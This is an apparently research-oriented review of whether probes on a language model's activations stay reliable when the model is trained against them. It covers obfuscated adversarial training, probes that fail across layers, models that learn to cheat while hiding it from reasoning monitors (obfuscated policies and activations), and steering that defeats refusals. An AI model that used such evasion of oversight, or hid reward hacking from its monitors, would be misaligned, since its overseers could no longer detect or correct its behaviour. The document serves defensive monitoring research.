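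The experiment shows that one layer can hold 20 signals that a monitor can tell apart. But each signal marks only one person's secret, so if one disappeared, the others wouldn't replace it. The signals stayed separate because each was trained to mark different responses, whereas backups for the same behaviour would all learn from the same responses. The paper also reports that some disclosures produced only a weak signal, which limited both detection and attribution. Extra keys for the same person might well have been weak on those disclosures too. A simple test would be to give each person four keys, suppress one, and measure how often the other three miss the same disclosures.

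### Training the model to suit the probe

Obfuscated adversarial training (OAT) strengthens a harmfulness signal that the model already has, instead of adding an arbitrary one. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, fitted a linear probe to Llama 3 8B and froze it. They then repeatedly searched for disturbances that made the model respond harmfully while the probe scored its activations as harmless. After each search, they updated the model's weights, not the probe's, to reduce

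$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} + \lambda_{\text{KL}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the frozen probe's error on the disturbed harmful examples and on harmless ones. The second term again limits changes in the model's behaviour. Training thus changes the model to keep the original probe working, whereas a developer would normally refit the probe when the model changes.

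OAT made the probe much harder to evade but not secure. Before OAT, an attacker with full access to the model could reduce the probe's recall to zero at a 1% false-positive rate in about ten minutes, while getting harmful answers 95% of the time. After OAT, the attacker could still reduce recall to zero, but this took 64 times as many optimisation steps, or about ten hours, and the attacker got harmful answers 35% of the time. Bailey and colleagues expect that an attacker who gave more weight to getting harmful answers could do better than 35%. People who use a model only through a company's servers can't run this kind of attack directly, so the experiment is closer to a worst case than to ordinary use.

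A September 2026 case study examined what this kind of training had changed inside two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each model had a frozen probe on each of six layers, so the training could in principle have built up several separate signals. The changes were stored in small added weight matrices, each with room for 64 independent directions.

The matrices that write to the residual stream had learned to write largely along the probes' directions. But when an attack disturbed the model, one of the 64 channels accounted for 96% to 102% of the matrices' response along those directions. (The figure can exceed 100% because other channels slightly cancelled the main one.) The part of the response that the monitor could read was therefore almost one-dimensional, even with six probe layers. The matrices' other directions contributed almost nothing that the probes could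 use.

The layers also partly depended on one another. Most of the effect on the MLP outputs came from weights added at the same layer, but in the smaller model, the effect on the attention outputs depended more on changes that earlier layers had made to the residual stream. Losing an early signal could therefore weaken some later ones.

The study set each monitor's threshold to flag 5 of 500 harmless examples. Attacks that did not target the probes were always caught. When the attacks also targeted all six probes, detection depended on how strongly they did so.

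| Pressure on the probes, in optimisation steps | Flagged, 1B model | Flagged, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 21.7% | 61.7% |
| 64 | 1.7% | 35.0% |
| 128 | 0% | 13.3% |
| 256 | 0% | 0% |

At the strongest setting, the monitor caught none of the 60 cases for either model, although the responses averaged about 0.81 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

The added signal helped while the pressure was weak. Removing the part of it that lay along the probes' directions reduced detection at 32 steps to about 10% in the smaller model and 53% in the larger one. Under stronger pressure, the signal failed differently in the two models. In the smaller model, the main channel kept pushing the probe scores up, but much larger changes elsewhere in the model outweighed it. In the larger model, the strongest attack also cut the added matrices' contribution by about 65%. More copies might have helped in the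 smaller model by strengthening the total signal. In the larger model, they would have helped only if they responded to different features of the input, so that the attack couldn't suppress them all in the same way.

The study had no matched control, such as the same models fine-tuned normally on the same data, so OAT may not be what made the response one-dimensional. Each model size had only one training run, and the 60 cases came from 20 prompts, each attacked from three starting points. The probes may not have measured quite the right thing, because they flagged 95% of harmful requests in the smaller model and all of them in the larger one even without an attack, when the models mostly refused.

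Even so, a one-dimensional response wouldn't be surprising, because the OAT loss doesn't reward a signal for working after another has failed. A developer could change that by hiding randomly chosen layers from the monitor at each training step, so that the remaining layers had to carry a readable signal on their own. The developer could then suppress one layer's signal at a time in this model, in a standard OAT model and in an ordinarily fine-tuned one. Comparing the results would show whether the training had produced any backup signals.

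## Does training against a monitor route around extra copies?

Obfuscated adversarial training changes a model so that its probe keeps working, but training can also make a probe fail. If a developer penalises whatever sets off the probe in order to stop the model misbehaving, the model may instead change the activations that the probe reads. Extra copies of a signal would help only if some of them survived this training. None of the experiments below first trained extra copies into a model, but several penalised one probe and then checked which others still worked. The experiments are fairly direct evidence about monitoring because they measured how well probes detect bad cases.

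The most detailed of them come from *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in November 2026.

### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a developer can still monitor a model after it has changed depends on how much of the monitor they are willing to replace. Goodfire's researchers distinguish five levels.

| Level | What the developer does | What success would show |
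|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applies the original probe unchanged | The old signal is still readable where it was |
| 2 | Refits a linear probe at the same layer | The concept is still linear, perhaps along a new direction |
| 3 | Fits a nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer still contains the information in some form |
| 4 | Reads a different layer of the same model | The information exists elsewhere in the model |
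| 5 | Has a separate model read the input or output | The text gives the behaviour away, whatever the first model represents |

Levels 2 to 4 require labelled examples and a reason to suspect that the old probe has failed, while level 1 requires neither. That failure is hard to notice, because a failed probe looks much like a working one with nothing to detect. A useful spare therefore has to work at level 1, meaning that a second original probe still raises the alarm when the first one can't. If only a refitted probe works, the monitor can be repaired but has no backup until then.

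### Using a score as a reward or as a gradient

A probe's score can enter training in two ways. Let $s_\theta(\tau)$ be the score of a text $\tau$ that a model with weights $\theta$ has written, and let $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ be the model's probability of writing it. The average score changes with the weights according to

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[s_\theta(\tau)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[s_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

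When a monitor's score is used as a training penalty, the gradient of the expected penalty has two terms. The first makes high-scoring texts less likely. The second changes the activations that a given text produces, so the same text gets a lower score. Treating the score as a plain reward keeps only the first term. Letting gradients pass through the score also keeps the second, which can lower the penalty without changing what the model writes.

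Goodfire compared these options by training the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine numbers to reach a target, and it could cheat by opening a file it had been told not to read. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions, raised the share of attempts that cheated from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then subtracted the score of a probe at layer 19 from the reward. This nearly eliminated cheating, whether or not gradients passed through the score, and the resulting models solved 96–98% of puzzles honestly.

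To test the probes, the researchers ran a fixed set of the original model's transcripts through the changed model every tenth update. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on bad cases and the accuracy on harmless ones. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column of the table roughly converts balanced accuracy to recall, assuming that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width and that the original threshold lay halfway between them.

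| Probe | Balanced accuracy | Implied recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, before training | 0.98 | 96% |
| Original probe, after training without gradients through its score | 0.87–0.90 | 47–59% |
| Original probe, after training with gradients through its score | 0.57 | 2% |
| Refitted probe | 0.97–0.98 | 92–96% |

Keeping gradients out of the score made a large difference, averaged over three runs. But the conversion suggests that even the better-preserved probe might miss about half of the cheating at a strict threshold. The paper describes such probes as "largely reliable", which seems generous for a monitor that must operate at a low false-positive rate.

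The cheating had almost stopped by then, so the probe's failure didn't hide any misbehaviour in this run. It would have been a problem if cheating had returned while the developer was still using the original probe.

### Pressure at one layer, damage at many

The harmfulness experiments are more discouraging about keeping copies in different layers. They trained two models that mostly comply with harmful requests (Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal direction) to lower a harmfulness score read at layer 19. One training method let gradients pass through the probe, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon and colleagues, 2026) had done. Another used a reward from a frozen copy of the original model, which read the new model's answers.

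Training with gradients through the probe lowered a judge's harm score (on a 0–1 scale) from about 0.7 to 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama. Training with the frozen copy's reward lowered it to 0.01 for both, but those models also refused 14–20% of safe prompts, compared with 2–10% for the other method.

The original probe's AUROC started at 0.87. When training passed gradients through the probe, its AUROC fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, while a refitted probe reached 0.84–0.86. When the same probe supplied only a reward, its AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86. In a test to isolate the cause, adding gradients through the probe to a training run that had none lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. None of these probes were strong monitors even before training. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.87 corresponds to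 a recall of only about 23% at a 1% false-positive rate.

The penalty used only layer 19, but the original probes from about layer 6 onward also lost accuracy. The probes on those other layers were in effect held-out copies, and they failed along with the layer 19 probe. This common-cause failure is strong evidence against treating probes on neighbouring layers as backups when a model is trained against a monitor. Probes on the first few layers held up better, but a developer would have to check whether probes that early detect anything more than particular words.

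Longer training made the results worse. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe at layer 19 had an AUROC of 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. Reversing its sign would have given 0.70, but a developer who didn't know the ranking had flipped would have been checking the wrong answers. Refitted linear probes still reached AUROCs of 0.83–0.87 across the layers.

How far a concept's direction rotated was a poor guide to whether its monitor still worked. In one Mistral run with the frozen copy's reward, the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations rotated by about 50°, yet the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. A probe can still work if some difference it can detect remains, and much of the rotation can happen in directions that don't affect its score. Recall therefore has to be measured directly, not inferred from the angle. The harmfulness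 results come from one run per setting.

### Why a blocked concept grows back

The same paper offers a theory of where a concept goes when training blocks it. The theory replaces the penalty with an extreme version of it, deleting the direction that carries the concept and then continuing training.

Suppose a small network predicts a label from some core features, which it may use, and one unwanted feature, which would also help. An encoder $W$ turns the input $x$ into an activation, a fixed projection $P$ deletes the unwanted feature's direction, and a set of output weights $w$ reads what remains. The prediction is $w^\top P W x$. If $\delta$ is the error on each example, gradient descent changes the encoder at the rate

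$$\dot W = -(Pw)\; \mathbb{E}[\delta x]^\top$$

The second factor, $\mathbb{E}[\delta x]$, measures which inputs the errors still correlate with. Right after the deletion, they correlate with the unwanted feature, because the network has just lost it. The first factor, $Pw$, is the part of the output weights that the deletion left alone, and it determines the direction in which the encoder will write. So the network starts to rebuild the missing feature along a direction that the next layer already reads.

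In an invented example, the label is $c + u$, where the core feature $c$ and the unwanted feature $u$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder stores $u$ in its first coordinate and $c$ in its second, and the output adds the two. Deleting the first coordinate leaves a prediction of $c$ and an error of $-u$. One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the second coordinate from $c$ to $c + 0.1u$, and another changes it to $c + 0.19u$. The deleted coordinate receives no gradient, so a probe that reads only that coordinate would detect nothing.

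The initial speed of this regrowth is proportional to how much the feature helps with the task. A concept that the model needs will therefore come back in a new place, where the original probe may not find it. But a redundant copy that serves only the monitor doesn't help with the task, so if training weakens it, nothing in the task would restore it.

In a transformer, block $k$ adds its output $f_k$ to the residual stream $r^{k-1}$ that it received. When training sends an error signal back from the point of the deletion after block $j$ to an earlier block $i$, it multiplies the signal by the product

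$$\prod_{k=i+1}^{j}\left(I + \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial r^{k-1}}\right)$$

The identity matrices $I$ carry the gradient back unchanged, and the other terms add corrections. Every block before the deletion therefore gets the same basic push to write the concept along the same direction. The same happens with a penalty that passes gradients through a linear probe. The probe's score is a weighted sum of everything the earlier blocks have written, so each block is pushed along the probe's weights. If one penalty moves all eighteen blocks together, they aren't independent backups. This fits the damage across layers in the harmfulness experiment, although the theory doesn't explain why it began around layer 6.

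### Frequent refitting and nonlinear codes

One countermeasure is to keep finding and deleting the concept's new direction. Goodfire tried this in a tiny residual network with one nonlinear block before the deletion and one after it. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it.

| How often the researchers refitted the deletion | $R^2$ of a linear probe | Accuracy right after a new deletion |
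|---|---|---|
| Every 20 steps or more | 0.90–0.93 | about 0.50 |
| Every 10 steps or fewer | at most 0.014 | 0.80 |

With slow refitting, the feature returned in linear form between deletions. It grew back mixed with the core features, so each new deletion removed some of those too, and accuracy fell even below 0.652. With frequent refitting, the linear probe found almost nothing, but the network was clearly still using the feature, and a nonlinear probe recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.99.

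The hidden code comes from how the network's units work. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit receives the sum of a core signal $a$ and the unwanted concept $b$. The part of its output that changes sign with $b$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(b + m\right), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|a+b| - |a-b|\right)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ and $m$ is their product, deleting the linear signal for $b$ leaves $m$ intact. As with the nonlinear copies described earlier, no linear probe can recover $b$ from $m$, but a later nonlinear layer that also has access to $a$ can compute $b$ exactly.

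This code is present before any refitting, and frequent refitting gives it time to grow. Every deletion resets the linear form to zero, although it regrows quickly. Linear deletions do not affect the nonlinear form, which grows slowly because a later block has to learn to decode it. Its share of the activation rose from 0.04 to about 0.29. When the researchers removed the later block, a nonlinear probe could still read the feature with an $R^2$ of 0.93, but accuracy dropped to 0.50 because nothing in the network could use the information.

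These numbers come from a single random seed in a toy network, under a harsher intervention than any realistic penalty. The researchers saw something similar in DINOv2, an image model. After they used LEACE to delete the background of bird photographs at one layer, a refitted linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.59 there, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers. In the language models, however, a nonlinear probe beat a refitted linear one by only 0.02 to 0.04, about the same as in a model trained without the penalty. So a signal can escape linear probes by taking a nonlinear form, but that doesn't explain how the harmfulness probes failed.

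A concept can also disappear from a layer. Some penalties on DINOv2's final layer made photographs with land backgrounds and those with water backgrounds converge to the same activations, and then even a refitted nonlinear probe did badly. Goodfire's researchers leave open possibilities besides moving, nonlinear encoding and disappearance. A model might also spread a concept over several tokens or layers, or combine it with several core features at once.

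### One probe, sixteen probes and ten probes

Libon and colleagues used probes as the only training signal for better behaviour. Their model writes answers, and the probes score every token. With $K$ probes, each token adds a penalty of

$$[1 + s_1]_+ + [1 + s_2]_+ + \dots + [1 + s_K]_+$$

where $s_k$ is the score that probe $k$ gives to the token's activation, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the average penalty over all tokens. A positive score from any probe counts as an alarm. The loss reaches zero only when all $K$ probes score every token at $-1$ or below, so adding probes to the loss adds targets. A separate penalty limits changes to the model's answers on harmless prompts.

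With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero but the harm score stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. Activations for harmful and harmless answers shifted together past the fixed threshold, so the probe stopped flagging harmful answers even though the two groups remained separable. A developer could have noticed this early without labelled harmful examples, because the probe's average score on harmless answers was also falling.

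Updating the probes after each training step worked much better. Harm scores fell substantially while the models kept at least 95% of their general performance. The updated probe's direction rotated by up to 90° as it followed the changing activations. But the models rarely learned to refuse. They often answered a harmful request as if it were about something innocent, and a large share of Mistral's responses were disrupted text. On a test of honesty under pressure, Qwen3-14B improved from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with sixteen nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. Its answers stayed coherent.

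More probes therefore gave a better training signal for honesty, but the benefit was less consistent for harmfulness. Sixteen nonlinear probes beat a single linear one on Llama, but in a sweep from 1 to 64 nonlinear probes on Mistral, the trade-offs between safety and usefulness largely overlapped, and only 64 did slightly better. The extra probes don't give a monitor redundancy, because training puts pressure on every probe in the loss at once. The table shows the AUROC of new linear probes fitted after training.

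| Model and property | Before training | After training against one linear probe | After training against sixteen nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The losses are small, and with 250 test examples per class, some may be noise. They support the paper title's claim of "without losing monitorability" only at level 2. When Goodfire repeated the method, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.64 on Mistral and 0.52 on Llama at the checkpoints with the best trade-off. Continuously updating the training probe did not preserve the original probe's performance.

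A high AUROC after refitting can also be less reassuring than it looks. When one of the trained models answered a request about making a bomb with a harmless recipe, a newly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Libon and colleagues take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the answer was harmless, so the probe may have been responding to vocabulary. On the honesty test, a probe fitted to other examples of lying had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69–0.72 afterwards.

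Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested held-out probes. They trained Gemma 3 1B with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better response in each pair. Either a text classifier, one probe or the average of ten probes chose the less toxic response. They kept two other probes out of the training and later fitted two new ones. Before training, the model gave toxic responses to 23% of prompts.

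| What chose the better response | Toxic responses after training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Wehner and Fritz conclude that diverse probes bring minimal practical benefit because refitting recovers high accuracy anyway. Their figures fit this conclusion poorly, since refitting after training with one probe gave an AUROC of 0.926, while held-out probes reached 0.994 without refitting after training with ten. But the gain could easily be noise. Each condition had one run, and the trained models gave toxic responses to only 11 to 15 of 100 test prompts, so the AUROCs may depend on very few bad cases.

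In a second experiment, the model was trained on toxic comments with a penalty from frozen probes, and gradients could pass through the probes. Held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.943–0.947 whether the penalty used one probe or ten, compared with 0.957 without a penalty. The penalty was weak, since toxic responses fell only from 38% to 35%. Using ten probes instead of one may therefore help when the probes label examples, but it seems to make little difference when the model can learn from their gradients.

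### When a penalty leads to honesty

Keeping gradients out of the probe's score protects the probe, but the model can still learn to write text that scores well without behaving better. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming problems in which the model could pass the one test it was given by returning the expected answer. Hidden tests revealed the cheating. A deception probe measured, in effect, whether the model would be lying if it said its answer was truthful, and the researchers subtracted the probe's score from the reward.

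They classified the results by applying a probe to the same output in both the original model and the trained one.

| Outcome | Does the model cheat? | Probe on the trained model | Probe on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | Silent | Silent |
| Blatant deception | Yes | Fires | Fires |
| Obfuscated activations | Yes | Silent | Fires |
| Obfuscated policy | Yes | Silent | Silent |

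Obfuscated activations appeared under standard reinforcement learning, with no probe in the reward. The researchers attribute this to a change in the model's beliefs, so a monitor can lose its signal even when nobody trains against it. Obfuscated policies appeared when the probe was in the reward. The models added text that justified or praised their answers, and the probes no longer detected deception.

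An obfuscated policy is hard to catch with redundancy, because the change is in the text the model writes. A probe on an untouched copy of the original model also misses it, so more copies of the same signal in the trained model probably would too. A monitor that checks something else, such as whether the program passes new tests, would not have this weakness.

But penalties often did lead to honesty, and models became more honest when both the probe's penalty and the penalty for drifting from the original model were stronger. Taufeeque and colleagues report reliably honest results once the drift penalty had a weight of 0.1. With high enough weights on both penalties, the models performed about as well as models trained without any incentive to cheat. This suggests that the strength of the penalties can matter more than the number of probes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that obfuscated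 activations may be a smaller worry in reinforcement learning than feared, but that developers need proper validation to rule out an obfuscated policy.

### Does an activation monitor back up a text monitor?

Text and activations are different channels, so training against a monitor of one might leave the other intact. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested this on open models. The models earned rewards for completing programming tasks and for satisfying a monitor that read their written reasoning. They learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. Linear probes on the activations behind that reasoning still had high recall when the text monitor failed. This happened both on tasks with an honest solution and on a task where cheating was the only way to earn the reward.

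Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effect of similar pressure on text. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. According to a passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of cheating that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so a monitor that relied on such mentions could have caught at most 88.8% of cases at the start and 63.6% at the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the decline.

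These results are the best argument for a second monitor in a different channel, but the channels are not fully independent. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that removing system prompts, written reasoning and other text that revealed a behaviour lowered the AUROC of probes by 8 to 38 percentage points. In models trained to behave badly without mentioning it, a probe for deliberate underperformance had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text. If a probe mostly reads what the model has written about its intentions, training that removes those words will weaken both monitors.

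The two sets of results may differ because of what the probes learned to detect. A model that is cheating on a program has to represent the cheat to carry it out, whereas a model that underperforms might not represent its underperformance in a form the probe can use. Neither study settles this, but a developer could check by deleting all explicit mentions of the behaviour from the test transcripts and measuring both monitors' recall again.

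### Should developers train on interpretability signals at all?

Some people think developers should never use interpretability signals in training. Zvi Mowshowitz called this "the most forbidden technique" in 2025, and Libon and colleagues cite him for this view. They argue that training pushes the model to satisfy any signal in the objective, so the monitor may stop working while the bad behaviour remains. The frozen probes show that this can happen. It is especially serious for deception, where a developer may have no other evidence of what the model is doing.

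On the other side, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued in 2026 that researching how to use model internals in training is reasonable. Libon and colleagues agree, and point out that training on outputs alone can reward a model for merely looking aligned. Outputs were of little use in one of Goodfire's experiments. A model became more sycophantic during preference training, although a language-model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples, and filtering the data hardly helped. The researchers prevented the increase by penalising the influence of a sycophancy direction on the model's preferences, while still letting the model represent sycophancy. The original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted probe remained perfect.

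Avoiding training against a monitor doesn't keep it safe, either. In experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, even ordinary reinforcement learning shifted activations. According to Goodfire's paper, developers also exert indirect pressure whenever they adjust rewards after seeing a model cheat. The paper's main reply to critics is that the forms of evasion it reports are predictable, and each leaves a trace that a monitor at the right level can detect.

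That reply is only partly convincing. The researchers knew which concept to look for and had labelled examples of it, whereas a developer worried about an unfamiliar kind of deception might have neither. The largest model that Goodfire trained had 32 billion parameters, and the paper says it is an open question whether the results hold for frontier models and training runs. The evidence doesn't justify training on the only monitor a developer has. It does support the narrower position that using a probe's score as a reward is much less damaging than passing gradients through the probe, and that penalising a concept's influence can be less damaging than penalising its presence.

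### What a held-out copy would need

Leaving a probe out of the loss is not enough, as the failures from layer 6 onward show. The held-out probe also has to read something that the training doesn't move. Suppose an update shifts the activations at one layer by $-\eta w$, where $w$ holds the weights of the probe under pressure. A held-out probe with weights $u$ then changes its score by

$$\Delta s = -\eta\, u^\top w$$

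If the two probes' weights have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, the held-out probe's score falls half as much as the first probe's. If the weights are perpendicular, the held-out score doesn't fall at first, although later updates and nonlinear layers could still affect it. A developer could estimate this overlap before training by taking one trial step against the first probe and measuring how much the held-out scores change.

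The developer also has to keep the copy out of their own decisions. Picking the checkpoint where a held-out probe fires least, or rerunning training until it stops firing, puts selection pressure on the probe even without a gradient. Using the probe only for a final check would limit this pressure, but the developer must then be prepared to discard a model that fails.

Making the model need the copy for its task would help, because ordinary training might otherwise let the copy fade. But this may conflict with keeping the copy separate, since the theory predicts that useful concepts grow back along directions that other parts of the model already use. Nobody has shown that a model can be trained to depend on two encodings of one safety concept while a penalty suppresses only one.

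Even a good copy needs regular testing on its own. Running the same labelled transcripts through successive checkpoints, as Goodfire does, is a way to do this with few resources. Transcripts from the current model would need to be added occasionally, because the old ones may not represent a model that has learned new ways to misbehave.

Running a probe on a frozen copy of the original model avoids the problem of shifting activations, because further training can't change the copy's weights. But the copy processes only the text that the new model produces, so the probe can't detect changes in the new model's internal representations, and an obfuscated policy can evade it.

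## Does a clearer internal signal also make a model easier to manipulate?

A probe reads a direction in a model's activations, and anyone who can edit those activations can also shift them along that direction. Training a model to carry a clearer harmfulness signal, or several copies of one, might therefore help both the monitor and an attacker who wants to control the model. Most of the evidence concerns how models behave when researchers shift their activations, rather than how much a monitor detects.

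### How steering works

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

Here $r$ is a direction of length 1, and $\alpha$ sets how far steering moves the activation along it. A positive $\alpha$ moves the activation towards the concept and a negative one moves it away. Ablation sets the component along $r$ to zero, whereas steering shifts it by the same amount for every input. If a harmful request has a component of 3, steering with $\alpha = -5$ changes it to −2, which might be lower than the component for most harmless requests. Subtracting the refusal direction makes many models comply with harmful requests.

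Researchers often use the same vectors to monitor and steer models. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) extracts concept vectors with one method and uses them for both. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained with a built-in vector for each of many concepts. The researchers also steer the model with these vectors, and consider them better suited to steering because the model already relies on them. This is consistent with the objection that a signal that is both clear and useful to the model also makes the model easier to manipulate.

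### Making the signal harder to read

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) argue that models with wider activations represent abstract concepts more linearly, which makes the models easier to steer. They therefore used two methods to compress some of the models' representations into fewer dimensions, which is roughly the opposite of adding redundancy.

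The first method changes how attention heads compare tokens. A head compares a vector for the current token, called a query, with vectors for earlier tokens, called keys. Teo and colleagues multiplied the queries and keys of one head per layer by a random matrix that shortens them but roughly preserves the distances between them. In Llama 2 7B, this reduced them from 128 dimensions to 64. The second method inserts a bottleneck after the model's first layer:

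$$x' = \sigma\left(x\, W_{\text{down}} W_{\text{up}}\right)$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ shrinks the activation to half its width, $W_{\text{up}}$ expands it again, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function. The researchers then trained each modified model to refuse harmful prompts. They also trained the bottleneck models on ordinary instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, steered | Harmful requests refused, direction removed | Harmless requests refused, no attack | School mathematics score |
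|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3% | 7% | 0% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B, random projection | 94% | 96% | 28% | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B, bottleneck | 95% | 97% | 0% | 21% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, original | 41% | 14% | 0% | 51% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, random projection | 90% | 98% | 25% | 15% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B, bottleneck | 82% | 78% | 7% | 45% |
| Qwen2 7B, original | 11% | 0% | 1% | 82% |
| Qwen2 7B, random projection | 89% | 98% | 12% | 28% |
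| Qwen2 7B, bottleneck | 23% | 65% | 3% | 28% |

Random projection made all three models much harder to steer into complying, but it ruined their mathematics. The bottleneck balanced protection and mathematics well for Llama and reasonably well for Gemma, but it gave Qwen little protection and cut its mathematics score by two thirds. Some of the protection came from the extra refusal training. Without any projection, that training raised Llama's refusals under steering from 3% to 66%, although it did almost nothing for Qwen. The modified models also remained fairly easy to steer towards refusal, and when steered that way they refused 30–76% of harmless requests.

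Linear probes refitted to the modified models separated harmful from harmless prompts clearly less accurately in Llama and Gemma, and slightly less accurately in Qwen. In Llama and Gemma, resistance to steering therefore came with a weaker signal for a monitor. This is evidence against the proposal to strengthen such signals, though the study didn't measure a monitor's recall at a low false-positive rate.

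The link between how clear a signal is and how easily the model can be steered is weaker than it first looks. Random projection raised Qwen's refusals under steering from 11% to 89% with only a slight loss of probe accuracy. The much smaller Qwen2 0.5B separates harmful and harmless prompts less cleanly to begin with, yet steering cut its refusals to 1%, so a signal that is hard to read evidently doesn't guarantee a model that is hard to steer.

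The theory behind the methods has a similar gap. Teo and colleagues show that the ability of linear functions to fit random labels is at most proportional to $\sqrt{D/N}$, for $D$ dimensions and $N$ examples. Halving $D$ lowers this bound by 29%, but that doesn't mean any particular push will fail. Neither method permanently narrows the residual stream. Random projection affects only one head's comparisons in a layer, and the layers after the bottleneck can write to the full width again. The training may have protected the models mainly by changing how they produce refusals, as fail-closed training does.

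Neither change made text-only attacks harder. An automated search for adversarial prompts succeeded 42% of the time on the original Llama, 43% with the bottleneck and 53% with random projection. A developer who weakens the signal to resist steering could therefore end up with a poorer monitor and still be as vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

### Good readers can be weak levers

The main reply to the objection is that the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for causing it. In the earlier example, a layer stores a concept $S$ and an unrelated quantity $N$ as the pair $(S + N,\ N)$, so the best probe has weights $(1, -1)$. Changing the concept moves the average activation along $(1, 0)$. If behaviour depends only on movement along that line, a push along the probe's weights has 71% of the effect of an equally long push along $(1, 0)$, because part of the push changes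 $N$.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a whole family of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto \left(\Sigma_W + \lambda I\right)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

$\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each group. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for this variation, while a very large one leaves only $\Delta\mu$. The researchers compared pushes that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

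The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the plain difference in averages. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in averages. For sentiment, it steered about as well, although directions between the two steered better than either. Different directions were therefore best for reading and steering, but an attacker who knew only the probe's weights could still have used them to steer the model.

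The gap between detecting a signal and controlling behavior can be much wider. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places and people. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated these from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model often made up answers about the invented ones. The cosine similarity between a detection direction and the direction that produced refusals was only 0.12. When the researchers removed the detection signal near the end of the model, the next-word prediction in their example hardly changed.

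However, pushing along that detection direction did cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, and pushing along a second detection direction increased them. Galeone and colleagues also found a single direction that worked for both reading and steering. It showed whether the model would wrap its output in code formatting, and adding it always prevented this formatting.

Safety-relevant concepts show the same mixed pattern. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports that pushing on the deception signal in Llama 3.1 8B often shifted the model's judgement of whether a transcript was deceptive, but barely changed how deceptive its own answers were. For recognising high-stakes situations and for sycophancy, the best layers to push were 6–10, while the best layer to read was 20 for high-stakes situations and 19 for sycophancy.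 A monitor might therefore be able to read a signal after the point where pushing is most effective. The experiment generated only 24 answers per setting, so it could have missed moderate effects on behaviour.

### Deception that is readable in one place and steerable from another

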